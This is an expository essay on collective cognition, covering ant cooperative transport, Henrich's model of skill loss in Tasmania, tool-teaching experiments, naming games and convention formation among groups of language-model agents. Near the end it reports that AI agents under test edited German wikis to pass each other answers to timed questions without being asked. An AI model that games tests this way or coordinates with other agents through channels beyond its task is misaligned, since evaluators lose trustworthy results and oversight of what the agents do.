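An ant in a group of 80 understands the puzzle no better than an ant on her own. Dreyer and colleagues explain why the group does better with a computer model in which every ant follows the same rule. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds she stops leading and pulls in the direction the load is moving at the point where she holds it. Ants constantly let go and new ones take their place, so the group keeps getting new information about where the nest is. *Connecting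 cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) also describes this.

In a small group, a single newcomer can swing the load round, so the load wanders almost at random. In a large group, most ants are pulling with the motion, so the load keeps going the same way. When it hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening. This is similar to keeping one hand on the wall, which gets a person out of many mazes. The ants also drift off the wall now and then, which keeps them from circling forever. The load's persistent motion serves as a short-term memory, although no ant has to remember anything. In *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, Tomer Czaczkes (2025), a biologist not involved in the study, considers this memory its most exciting finding.

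The ants probably communicate through the load. *Consensus or Deadlock?*, a modelling study of ants carrying objects together, notes that there is no evidence of direct signals between them once they have recruited enough helpers. If each ant responds only to how the object moves, joint carrying is another case of stigmergy. Pulling on the load can also correct the group's course. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, a robot had to pull with the force of two or three ants to reverse a moving load, but in nature one informed ant can steer a group through a series of smaller turns. Feinerman says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that ants relying on collective motion alone would get stuck in dead ends, and that individuals who know the way free them.

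The 80 ants also had 80 times the brainpower of one, so the comparison doesn't meet Fan and colleagues' standard of equal resources. A few single ants solved the puzzle, so if 80 ants had each worked alone on a small copy, at least one might well have succeeded. But more attempts alone wouldn't explain why the load moved differently in a large group.

### What talking did for people

Silent groups of people also pulled together, but this made them worse at the puzzle. The handles showed that a few people started each movement, their combined pulls acting as a kind of majority vote, and then everyone else followed. The groups favoured the most obvious move, which in this puzzle was usually wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who can't discuss a choice tend to back the option they expect others to pick, even if they prefer a better one. People standing around a large object may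 also not see the whole layout.

Groups that could talk usually did so for tens of seconds before they moved anything. This gave people time to argue for a less obvious move, but it slowed the groups down. Talking also did little to help them identify and follow their most able member.

These results support a weaker version of the language claim. Language made up for a disadvantage that silent groups of people had and ants did not. Ants all apply the same rule, so their efforts fit together without discussion, while people come up with different plans that they have to reconcile. The experiment is less informative about how much a group of people can gain from language, because a single person could often solve the puzzle. The silent groups had also just lost their normal way of working together, whereas the ants were carrying a load as they always do.

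### What a colony cannot do

Insects cooperate by the thousands or millions without symbols, so cooperation on that scale does not always require a shared language. Language could still be necessary for flexible cooperation on tasks that neither evolution nor a designer has prepared the agents for.

Even behaviour that looks like planning can come from a fixed response. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman, 2025) reports that while some longhorn crazy ants haul a large piece of food, others clear pebbles from the route ahead. In experiments with small beads in place of pebbles, ants removed 259 beads in four trials with one large piece of food, compared with 12 in six trials with a pile of crumbs, which ants can carry individually. Clearing helps because a corridor full of beads raised the typical time for a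 large load to pass from 13 seconds to about three minutes, but for crumbs only from one second to two.

Yet the ants cleared the path in response to fresh scent marks, without needing to know about the load. Some removed beads even when there was no large food item. Fonio and colleagues conclude that individual ants have no internal picture of what the clearing is for. The colony prepares for a future event only because evolution has linked the scent marks to clearing.

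A colony can apply its existing rules to a new obstacle, as the ants did with the T, but it cannot invent a new job, describe it to the workers and divide it among them. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017), a review of research on how colonies process information, concluded that the most complex collective processes known at the time were simple compared with the nerve circuits that guide a single ant home. Groups of ants can do things that one ant cannot, but a colony is not equivalent to a large brain with ants as its cells.

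Insects also can't correct each other by argument. A scout bee can butt a dancer with her head to make her stop, but she can't give her a reason. Army ants sometimes lose the main trail and follow each other's scent in a circle until they die of exhaustion. An ant that wanders out of the circle has no way to tell the others that they are in one.

Individual insects do learn. Ants remember routes, and young honeybees dance more accurately if they have first followed experienced dancers. But what a colony can do together changes mainly through natural selection, over many generations, while people can also pass on skills that someone has just worked out.

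## Stone tools and Tasmania: knowledge that outlives its makers

Someone who learns to build a canoe starts from earlier builders' design and may pass on a slightly better one. This accumulation of improvements is called cumulative culture. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, compare it to a ratchet, because people keep a successful change until somebody improves on it. After enough generations, a group can have skills that no member could have invented in a lifetime. For example, the hunters of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

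Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an animal's memories last at most as long as it lives, but a group can keep information indefinitely if its members go on copying it. This doesn't require language. *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes a 1972 experiment in which chimpanzees lived in groups of three, and researchers periodically replaced the longest-standing member with a newcomer. The first two groups avoided a pair of unfamiliar objects, but a member of the third began to play with one of them, and later groups continued to do so after that animal had left. This was a tradition but not a cumulative one, because the chimpanzees didn't build on it.

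How much knowledge a group accumulates may depend on how many people take part and how well they can teach each other. Tasmania is the best-known test case for whether the number of people matters.

### What happened in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that this isolation caused the Tasmanians to lose some of their technology.

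When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the Bass Strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. Yet the Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although one archaeologist suspects that these bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians never fished.

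Henrich assumed that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else. In his explanation, too few people were left to learn from one another.

### How a smaller group could lose a skill

Suppose that N people practise a skill, such as making nets, and that z measures how good each of them is. In Henrich's model, the skill passes on as follows:

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group.
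2. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn.
3. Copies also vary, by an amount β. Through luck or experiment, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
4. The best of these learners becomes the one whom everybody copies next.

Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This makes the sums simple. The best of N people is expected to be better than the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Learners who copy that person fall short on average by α − βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore

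Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N).

The average rises if the advantage of copying the best person outweighs what gets lost in copying. The two balance when the number of learners is

N* = exp(α/β − ε).

If α/β is 7, then N* = exp(6.423), or about 616 people. A larger group gets better at the skill over time, and a smaller one gets worse.

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners. He started from an estimated population of 4,000, left out the children, and halved the rest because men and women learned different skills. The lower figure also leaves out older people. The table sets β to 1 and compares 800 learners with an illustrative pool of 4,000 learners before the island was cut off.

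| Difficulty of copying, α | Critical number of learners, N* | Change in skill with 4,000 learners | Change in skill with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

When the pool shrinks, people get worse at the skill in the third row but still get better at the two easier ones. This would fit the Tasmanian stone tools, which became somewhat finer over the millennia when bone tools disappeared. The model can also explain why nobody brought a lost skill back for good. A gifted person might reinvent it, but the people who copied it would lose it again.

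Because N enters through its logarithm, each additional learner helps less than the last. Doubling the number of learners adds about 0.69β, whether the group grows from 10 to 20 or from a million to two million. Variation among learners also helps, because if everyone makes the same mistake, nobody finds an improvement by accident.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology may simply have been adequate for the conditions they lived in. Henrich had tried to rule this out by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also compared the Tasmanians with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern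 Australia who had little contact with the mainland. The two groups tied for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. The Tiwi are the weaker example, since tropical foragers tend to have simpler tools than temperate ones anyway.

A more damaging objection is that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, according to Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, but after giving up bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, threaded necklaces of pierced shells and built bark canoes, all of which were harder. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women often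 had to pull while swimming. If bone points are the only certain loss, Tasmania is poor evidence for the model, whether or not the model is right about other places.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. Simulations in which learners copied only a parent, or did whatever most people did, showed no link between group size and skill. Henrich had considered a mixture, in which a share p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, and found that this multiplies the rate of change by p but leaves N* the same. However, his formula gives no change when p is zero, so it assumes that children on average lose no skill when they copy their parents. That assumption is generous, given how much they lose in the model when they copy an expert.

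The model requires people to switch to a simpler method when they get worse at something. They may do so, but they could also respond in other ways. A village whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 could practise more, trade for fish, eat something else or put up with the smaller catch.

### Does a larger population have better tools?

If Henrich is right, larger societies should generally have more complex technology. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this while allowing for at least one other possible cause. Two supported the prediction. Of the six that did not, four found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as how likely a food source was to fail.

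The effect of population size on tools may depend on how people get their food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers, several surveys have found risk to be a better predictor than population size. Even among farmers and herders, the cause may be the division of labour more than a larger choice of people to copy. Larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice, like Adam Smith's full-time nail-makers.

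Henrich and several colleagues replied to Vaesen's group in 2016. They argued that such tests often count the members of an ethnic group, whereas the theory concerns how many people learn from each other. Henrich had defined N this way from the start. A band of 300 hunters who trade with their neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands of learners. The reply fairly answers many of the negative results, but not the objection about bone points. It also makes the theory harder to test, because nobody recorded who learned from whom in prehistory.

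### Group size in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom, but their results have conflicted too. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. They first showed the players how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Over repeated rounds, larger groups lost less of this knowledge, improved the designs more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

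Caldwell and Millen asked people to build paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. Their basic method, from *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution* (2008), was to run chains of ten people in which newcomers gradually replaced earlier members. Later members built planes that flew further. But when Caldwell and Millen varied how many people were present at a time, larger groups had no advantage.

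Fay and colleagues (2019) went further in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. In their experiment, 543 people built paper aeroplanes, some of them after seeing planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations only in chains where each person saw one earlier plane. Learners who saw four had better planes to copy but didn't make good use of them, possibly because there was too much to take in.

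Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Derex and colleagues gave their players a good design and tested whether groups could preserve it, much as in Henrich's model. The aeroplane builders started with what they already knew about a familiar toy, so they had little expert knowledge to lose. The aeroplane experiment also covered a narrower range of group sizes. By Henrich's formula, going from one model to four adds 1.4β to the gain from copying, while going from 2 players to 16, as in Derex's experiment, adds 2.1β. The formula also assumes that learners can identify the best example and focus on it, and Fay's results suggest that this gets harder as the number of examples grows.

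These experiments therefore support a limited version of Henrich's idea. A larger group can preserve a difficult skill better if its members can tell whom to copy. All the groups had far fewer members than the hundreds of people in his Tasmanian example.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

The people in Henrich's model copy each other, but the equations are the same whether or not they use words. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested what words add by teaching 184 people to knap flint. A knapper hits a lump of flint, called the core, with a hammerstone to break off a sharp flake. Early human relatives began making such flakes about 2.5 million years ago, in a tradition called the Oldowan.

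A trained knapper started each chain of learners. Each participant had five minutes to learn, took a test and then helped the next person learn. The test was to make as many good flakes as possible from one core. All learners had their own core and hammerstone, but what else they had depended on the condition. The figures below are estimates for the first learner in a chain.

| Condition | What the learner had to go on | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Hits that produced a usable flake |
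|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation or emulation | Also watching the tutor work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | Also a tutor who could slow down, turn to give a better view and correct the learner's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestural teaching | Also any gestures, but no sounds | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | Also speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

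Just watching the tutor made no clear difference on any of the six measures. Knappers strike fast, and an observer can easily miss where the hammerstone lands and at what angle. Basic teaching raised the share of usable flakes from 58 to 72 percent, and speech added almost nothing to that gain. Speech helped learners more in getting flakes out of the core efficiently. Those who could talk with their tutor produced about 60 percent more usable flakes than those who saw only finished ones, and roughly three times as many of their hits succeeded.

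The advantage had faded by the fifth person in a chain, when success per hit and the share of usable flakes were similar in all conditions. In the chains where people could talk, later members said less, and less of what they said was correct. They soon lost the advice about the platform angle, the angle at the edge of the core where the knapper strikes, but simpler advice about striking near the edge survived longer. Morgan and colleagues blame the five-minute lessons, since real knappers practise for years. They expect more practice would have made the benefits of teaching last longer, but accept that results in the different conditions might still have converged eventually.

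Participants in the last condition could gesture as well as speak, so the results don't show that speech is better than gesture. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* tested speech alone and found that it taught knapping less well than gesture alone. An earlier experiment cited by Morgan and colleagues found no difference between speech and gesture for a harder knapping technique, but it recorded only whether learners succeeded or failed.

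Morgan and colleagues use their results to argue that stone tools and language evolved together. Because each richer form of teaching helped somewhat more than the last, natural selection could have favoured every step from pointing to speech. They also suggest that Oldowan tools hardly changed for 700,000 years partly because their makers had only weak ways to pass on improvements. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because all the participants, including those who weren't allowed to speak, were modern students who had spoken a language since childhood.

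### Learning from a finished object

In the aeroplane experiments, by contrast, designs improved even without teaching. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009), Caldwell and Millen divided 700 people into 70 small groups and varied whether learners could watch others at work, inspect the finished planes or receive teaching. Any one of these, even just inspecting the finished planes, was enough for later planes to fly further.

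A paper aeroplane is unusually easy to copy, because anyone can unfold a finished one and see the creases. In *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task* (2014), participants had to build a device from reeds and clay that could hold a weight. They improved over time if they watched others at work, but not if they saw only finished devices. Morgan and colleagues likewise suggest that teaching helped little with aeroplanes because the task was so simple.

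The aeroplane results are also weaker evidence of cumulative culture than they appear. In Fay's experiment, people who practised alone improved about as much as the chains in which each person saw one earlier plane, so a chain of ten people may achieve no more than one person could with ten attempts. Cumulative culture is supposed to achieve more than one person could alone, and paper aeroplanes may be too simple to show this.

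### Which knowledge needs words

People can learn to make an object from the object alone if it shows how someone made it. Otherwise they have to watch the maker, and if the important movement is too quick or too slight to notice, the maker has to slow down or point. None of this requires symbols, and Oldowan knappers kept their craft going for hundreds of thousands of years, quite possibly without language.

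Words help more when the learner needs an idea that nobody can point to. A tutor can point to the edge of a core, but not to the rule that the angle has to stay below 90 degrees, which applies to every core, including ones the learner hasn't seen. Morgan and colleagues suggest that a label such as "platform angle" also helps learners become teachers, because they then know which part of the skill to pass on. The label only works if teacher and learner use it for the same thing, so a group needs some way to agree on its words.

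Knowledge about absent things depends on words even more. A parent can show a child which berries to pick, but needs language or something very close to it to warn that a harmless-looking plant made someone ill last winter. The experiments described here did not test this kind of knowledge, so they probably understate what language contributes to cumulative culture.

But language doesn't guarantee that a group keeps what it knows. The Tasmanians had songs, dances and stories, and they still stopped making bone points, whatever the reason. In the flint experiment, people who were free to talk lost the advice about angles within a few handovers. Writing helps because a text can be copied exactly and outlast everyone who understood it. AI agents that keep shared notes benefit in the same way. The reader still has to work out what the text means, and for a skill like knapping that takes practice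 with real stone.

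## Naming games: how a group comes to share a language

People who already share a language can agree on a new term, such as "platform angle", by discussing it, but the first words can't have started that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly suppose "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" met and agreed to call a cow a cow. The philosopher David Lewis's book, also called *Convention* (1969), explained how agents could settle on a meaning without such a meeting.

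### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis took an example from the American Revolution. A sexton in a Boston church tower can see whether British troops are leaving by land or by sea, and he hangs lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere can see only the lanterns and has to warn the countryside which way the troops are coming. Suppose that both routes are equally likely, and that both men score 1 if the warning is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average they score:

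| | Revere reads one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere reads one lantern as sea, two as land | Revere ignores the lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | **1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Sexton always hangs the same number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two combinations score 1, and they use opposite codes. Nothing about a single lantern makes it better suited to mean land, so either code works as long as both men use it. In this sense, the meaning of a symbol is conventional. If either man ignores what the other is doing, they do no better than guessing.

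The two men could agree on a code beforehand, but they don't have to. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Brian Skyrms studied populations in which strategies that score well become more common. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies leads the whole population to one of the two codes. If everyone ignores the signals, everyone scores 0.5. A few agents who share a code still score 0.5 with the others but score 1 with each other, so their code spreads.

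This argument fails when one state is much more common. If the troops leave by land nine times out of ten, a Revere who always warns of a land attack scores 0.9. If he starts acting on lanterns that most sextons hang at random, his score falls to 0.5, so a population can get stuck without a code. Having three states and three signals causes a different problem. In about 5 percent of simulations, the population settled on a code in which one signal covered two of the states, and the receiver was right only two-thirds of the time. These results led Skyrms to withdraw his earlier claim that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty".

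### Agreeing on a word in a larger group

In a group of a thousand, a word that works with one partner may fail with the next. The computer scientist Luc Steels began simulating this problem in the 1990s, and in 2006 Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues reduced it to a very simple procedure, the minimal naming game:

1. Pick two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer, who are both looking at the same object.
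2. The speaker says one of the words it knows for the object, chosen at random. If it knows none, it invents one.
3. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list.
4. If the hearer does know the word, both agents delete all their other words for the object.

Here is one possible run with four agents. The last four columns list the words that each agent knows after the conversation.

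| Speaker → hearer | Word | Hearer knows it? | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana → Ben | bix (new) | no | bix | bix | – | – |
| Cleo → Dan | tol (new) | no | bix | bix | tol | tol |
| Ben → Cleo | bix | no | bix | bix | tol, bix | tol |
| Dan → Ana | tol | no | bix, tol | bix | tol, bix | tol |
| Cleo → Ben | bix | yes | bix, tol | bix | bix | tol |
| Ana → Cleo | bix | yes | bix | bix | bix | tol |
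| Ben → Dan | bix | no | bix | bix | bix | tol, bix |
| Ana → Dan | bix | yes | bix | bix | bix | bix |

After four conversations the two words are tied. Cleo then happens to say "bix" instead of "tol", and "bix" stays ahead from that point. Once everyone knows only the same single word, nothing can change. As with the ants at the forked bridge, an early chance event determines the whole group's choice. No agent needs to know how large the group is or what most of its members are saying.

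In simulations where any agent can meet any other, the number of conversations each agent needs before the group agrees also grows more slowly than the group. It rises roughly with the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times as large needs about ten times as many conversations per agent.

People behave much like the simulated agents. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli had groups of up to 96 people play a naming game online, in which two players at a time tried to give a pictured face the same name. The whole group settled on one name when the researchers kept reshuffling the pairs, but different names survived in different parts of the network when people could play only with a few fixed neighbours.

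### How words come to have parts

A compositional language has parts that people can combine to say something new, which a list of names lacks. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) showed in the laboratory how such parts can arise. Their participants learned an "alien language" with words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first participant's words were random strings of syllables. Each person studied about half of the pictures with their words and then named all 27, including those they had never seen. Their answers became the language that the next person studied, in a chain of ten people.

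In the first experiment the language became easier to learn, but only because it lost most of its words. By the end of a chain, a handful of words covered everything, and one word might stand for anything that moved sideways. In the second experiment the researchers removed duplicates before passing the language on, so that no learner saw the same word for two pictures. The words then developed meaningful parts. In one chain the beginning of a word came to indicate the colour and the ending the movement, with "-plo" for things that bounced and "-pilu" for things that moved in a spiral.

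The participants did this unintentionally, since they all thought they were reproducing the language they had studied. But people who have seen only half of the words have to guess the rest, and they guess by following whatever pattern they notice. A pattern can survive because each learner can work it out from a few examples, while an irregular word disappears as soon as one learner doesn't study it.

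Removing duplicates stood in for the need to be understood. In 2015, Kirby and colleagues replaced this step with real communication by having pairs use the language with each other before the next pair learned it. Structure emerged in these chains, but not when the same two people kept using a language without new learners, because they could memorise each other's words.

Structure may also emerge without new learners. Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four or eight people invent words for moving shapes and use them with changing partners over many rounds. Although nobody joined or left, the groups developed systematic languages, and the groups of eight did so faster and more consistently than the groups of four. Raviv and colleagues attribute this to the variety of words that people in the larger groups met early on. Someone with seven partners can't easily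 remember what each of them calls everything, and a rule leaves less to remember. Too many examples seemed to hold learners back in Fay's aeroplane experiment, but here they may have pushed people towards a better system. Even the larger groups were very small, and everyone already spoke a language with grammar, so the experiment shows how structure spreads among language users, not how the first grammar arose.

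### Codes that neural networks invented

Between about 2016 and 2020, many AI researchers tried to get neural networks to invent languages from nothing. They usually used the referential game, which is Lewis's game with many more states. One network receives a target image and sends a symbol. A second network receives the symbol and several images, and picks the one it identifies as the target. Training rewards both networks when the choice is right. Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni reported in 2016 that pairs of networks learned to succeed almost every time.

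The meaning of the symbols was less clear. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni found in 2018 that networks trained on photographs could play nearly as well with images of random noise. Their symbols apparently referred to low-level properties of the image, not to concepts like "dog" or "chair".

Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) tested whether such codes were compositional. One network saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. The other could not see the object and had to find out two of these properties by asking questions. When the answering network had 64 symbols, it gave each object its own symbol and ignored the questions. The pair named both properties correctly for every object from training, but for only about a quarter of new ones. The score on new objects rose to about three-quarters when the researchers cut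 the answering network to four symbols and erased its memory after every question. Because it then had to use the same four symbols for colours, shapes and styles, it had to answer the question it was asked. As in Kirby's chains, the structure came from a limit on what the code's users could store.

Messages can also look meaningful without affecting the receiver. Ryan Lowe and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks on simple games in which each could send a message before acting. The messages often matched what the sender did next, and earlier researchers had taken such matches as a sign of communication. But the receivers were ignoring the messages, and the pairs scored just as well when the researchers scrambled them. A sender's messages matched its actions because the same internal layers produced both. Lowe and colleagues concluded that testing for communication requires changing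 a message and seeing whether the receiver acts differently. The same test would be worth applying to today's groups of AI agents, whose messages look meaningful because they are in English.

### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models don't have to invent a language, because each model can already use several, but they still have to settle which of many equally good expressions to use. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 agents play a naming game with ten letters of the alphabet as the names. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

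All four models tested settled on a single letter that every agent used, three of them within about 15 rounds of the whole population. Groups of 200 also agreed on one letter, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. The agents mostly repeated a letter if it had just matched and switched if it had not.

However, the groups favored some letters over others. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, yet the groups settled on M far more often. The preference appeared only after a few rounds. For example, after an agent running on Llama 3.1 has played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against another partner's M, it plays M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it plays Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this add up as agents keep meeting, and testing one agent without a history would not reveal them.

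These preferences also affect how easily a convention changes. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert all the others ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. An earlier laboratory study with people found that it took about 25 percent.

Group size can even reverse the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used pairs of words instead of letters. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until almost every group running the same model chose the same word. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.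 Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then had simple simulated agents draw from those records, so they didn't have to run ten thousand copies of the model. Where they compared these simulations with direct runs, the results closely matched.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In the largest of these experiments, the agents exchange no messages. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) had agents choose between two arbitrary options. An early version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Half of the agents start with each option. At every step, one agent receives a list of all the others and their current choices, and says which option it wants to support. It has no memory, and the prompt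 does not tell it to agree with anyone.

Nearly all of the ten models followed the majority in a way that fits one formula:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability of choosing the first option, and m is that option's lead, from −1 (nobody supports it) to 1 (everybody does). The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 picks that option 60 percent of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 77 percent of the time.

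A small lead grows only if β is greater than 1, much as a scent trail takes over only if n is greater than 1. Full agreement requires a larger β, because even in a unanimous group an agent occasionally picks the other option. For large β, the probability of this is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents makes about N·e^(−2β) stray choices when each agent chooses once. This number falls below one when β is greater than ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

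So larger groups need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force got weaker as the list of other agents got longer. The two lines cross at a critical size, beyond which agreement would take impractically long:

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested |

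These sizes are mostly estimates from measurements of β. The only reported run with 1,000 agents used GPT-4 Turbo. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The limit rose steeply with a model's general ability, so today's models may well have no practical limit on this task.

Researchers disagree about why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a re-analysis that imitates such experiments with much cheaper simulations, argues that agents fail to notice a narrow majority in a long list. They read a three-to-one majority correctly at any size. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major change in how well the models counted items as lists got longer, which suggests that the agents could have noticed the majority if asked to count.

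Either way, the limit seems to depend on the task as much as on the model. In the 2024 preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 200 Llama 3 70B agents agreed on a letter by meeting in pairs, but the same model has a critical size of about 30 when every agent has to read everyone's choice. In the paired task, an agent remembers only five encounters, so it has far less to take in, and it can tell from its score when it has matched its partner.

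De Marzo and colleagues compare their limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 to 300 others. The comparison is weak because nobody gave people the same task, and following a visible majority requires no relationships. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo says the result shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks. The agents responded to a list much as ants choosing a branch respond to a scent. The experiment therefore adds to the evidence that large groups can agree on something without discussing it.

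Discussion may even make agreement harder. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) had agents in a network try to settle on red or blue. Most open models formed larger single-colour groups without messages than when they could write to their neighbours, and they mostly failed to reach full consensus unless messages went to everyone. One exception was Llama 3 8B, which strongly preferred red from the start, so its messages may just have spread that preference.

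### Conventions that agents formed on their own

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis, and used them to pass each other answers to timed questions. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the complete record of edits to study how the agents worded their notes.

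The analysis covered 17 cases in which agents used two forms for the same thing, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a test. An agent writing on a page for the first time used each form roughly in proportion to how often it already appeared there. If three-quarters of the mentions on the page were "R4", the agent wrote "R4" about three-quarters of the time. When the page and the most recent edits elsewhere on the wiki favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time. Some habits were harder to displace, and agents that had seen only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 percent of the time.

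Because every agent copied mainly from the page in front of it, the wiki never settled on one set of terms. Each page was fairly consistent, but pages differed, like local dialects. The same happened to Centola and Baronchelli's players when they could play only with neighbours. The differences probably caused the agents little trouble, since an agent that reads English can work out from the context that "R4" and "#4" mean the same. Unlike the agents in a minimal naming game, a group with a full language can tolerate a good deal of disagreement about words.

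The record shows what was available to read but not what each agent read, so the evidence for copying is indirect. But the agents remembered nothing between tests, and most were active for only about two hours, so any agreement that lasted from one set of agents to the next must have passed through the pages.

### What talking adds to a pair's judgement

Agreeing on words is useful only if the words help the group do something. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues measured this for one simple task in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). Two people saw two brief displays of faint striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast, and each person privately decided which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

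Bahrami and colleagues found that the results fit a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are. Random noise blurs each person's impression of the difference in contrast. A person's sensitivity, s, is high when this noise is small. Confidence is the strength of the impression divided by the person's own noise. If the partners add up their confidence, the true difference counts s₁ + s₂ times, while two independent noises of size 1 combine to a noise of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

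s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Two equally good partners get 2s/√2, which is 41 percent more than either has alone. No method could achieve more because, as Pilgrim and colleagues note, pooling n independent judgements cuts the variance of the noise to 1/n of its original value. For two people, this reduces the typical error by a factor of √2.

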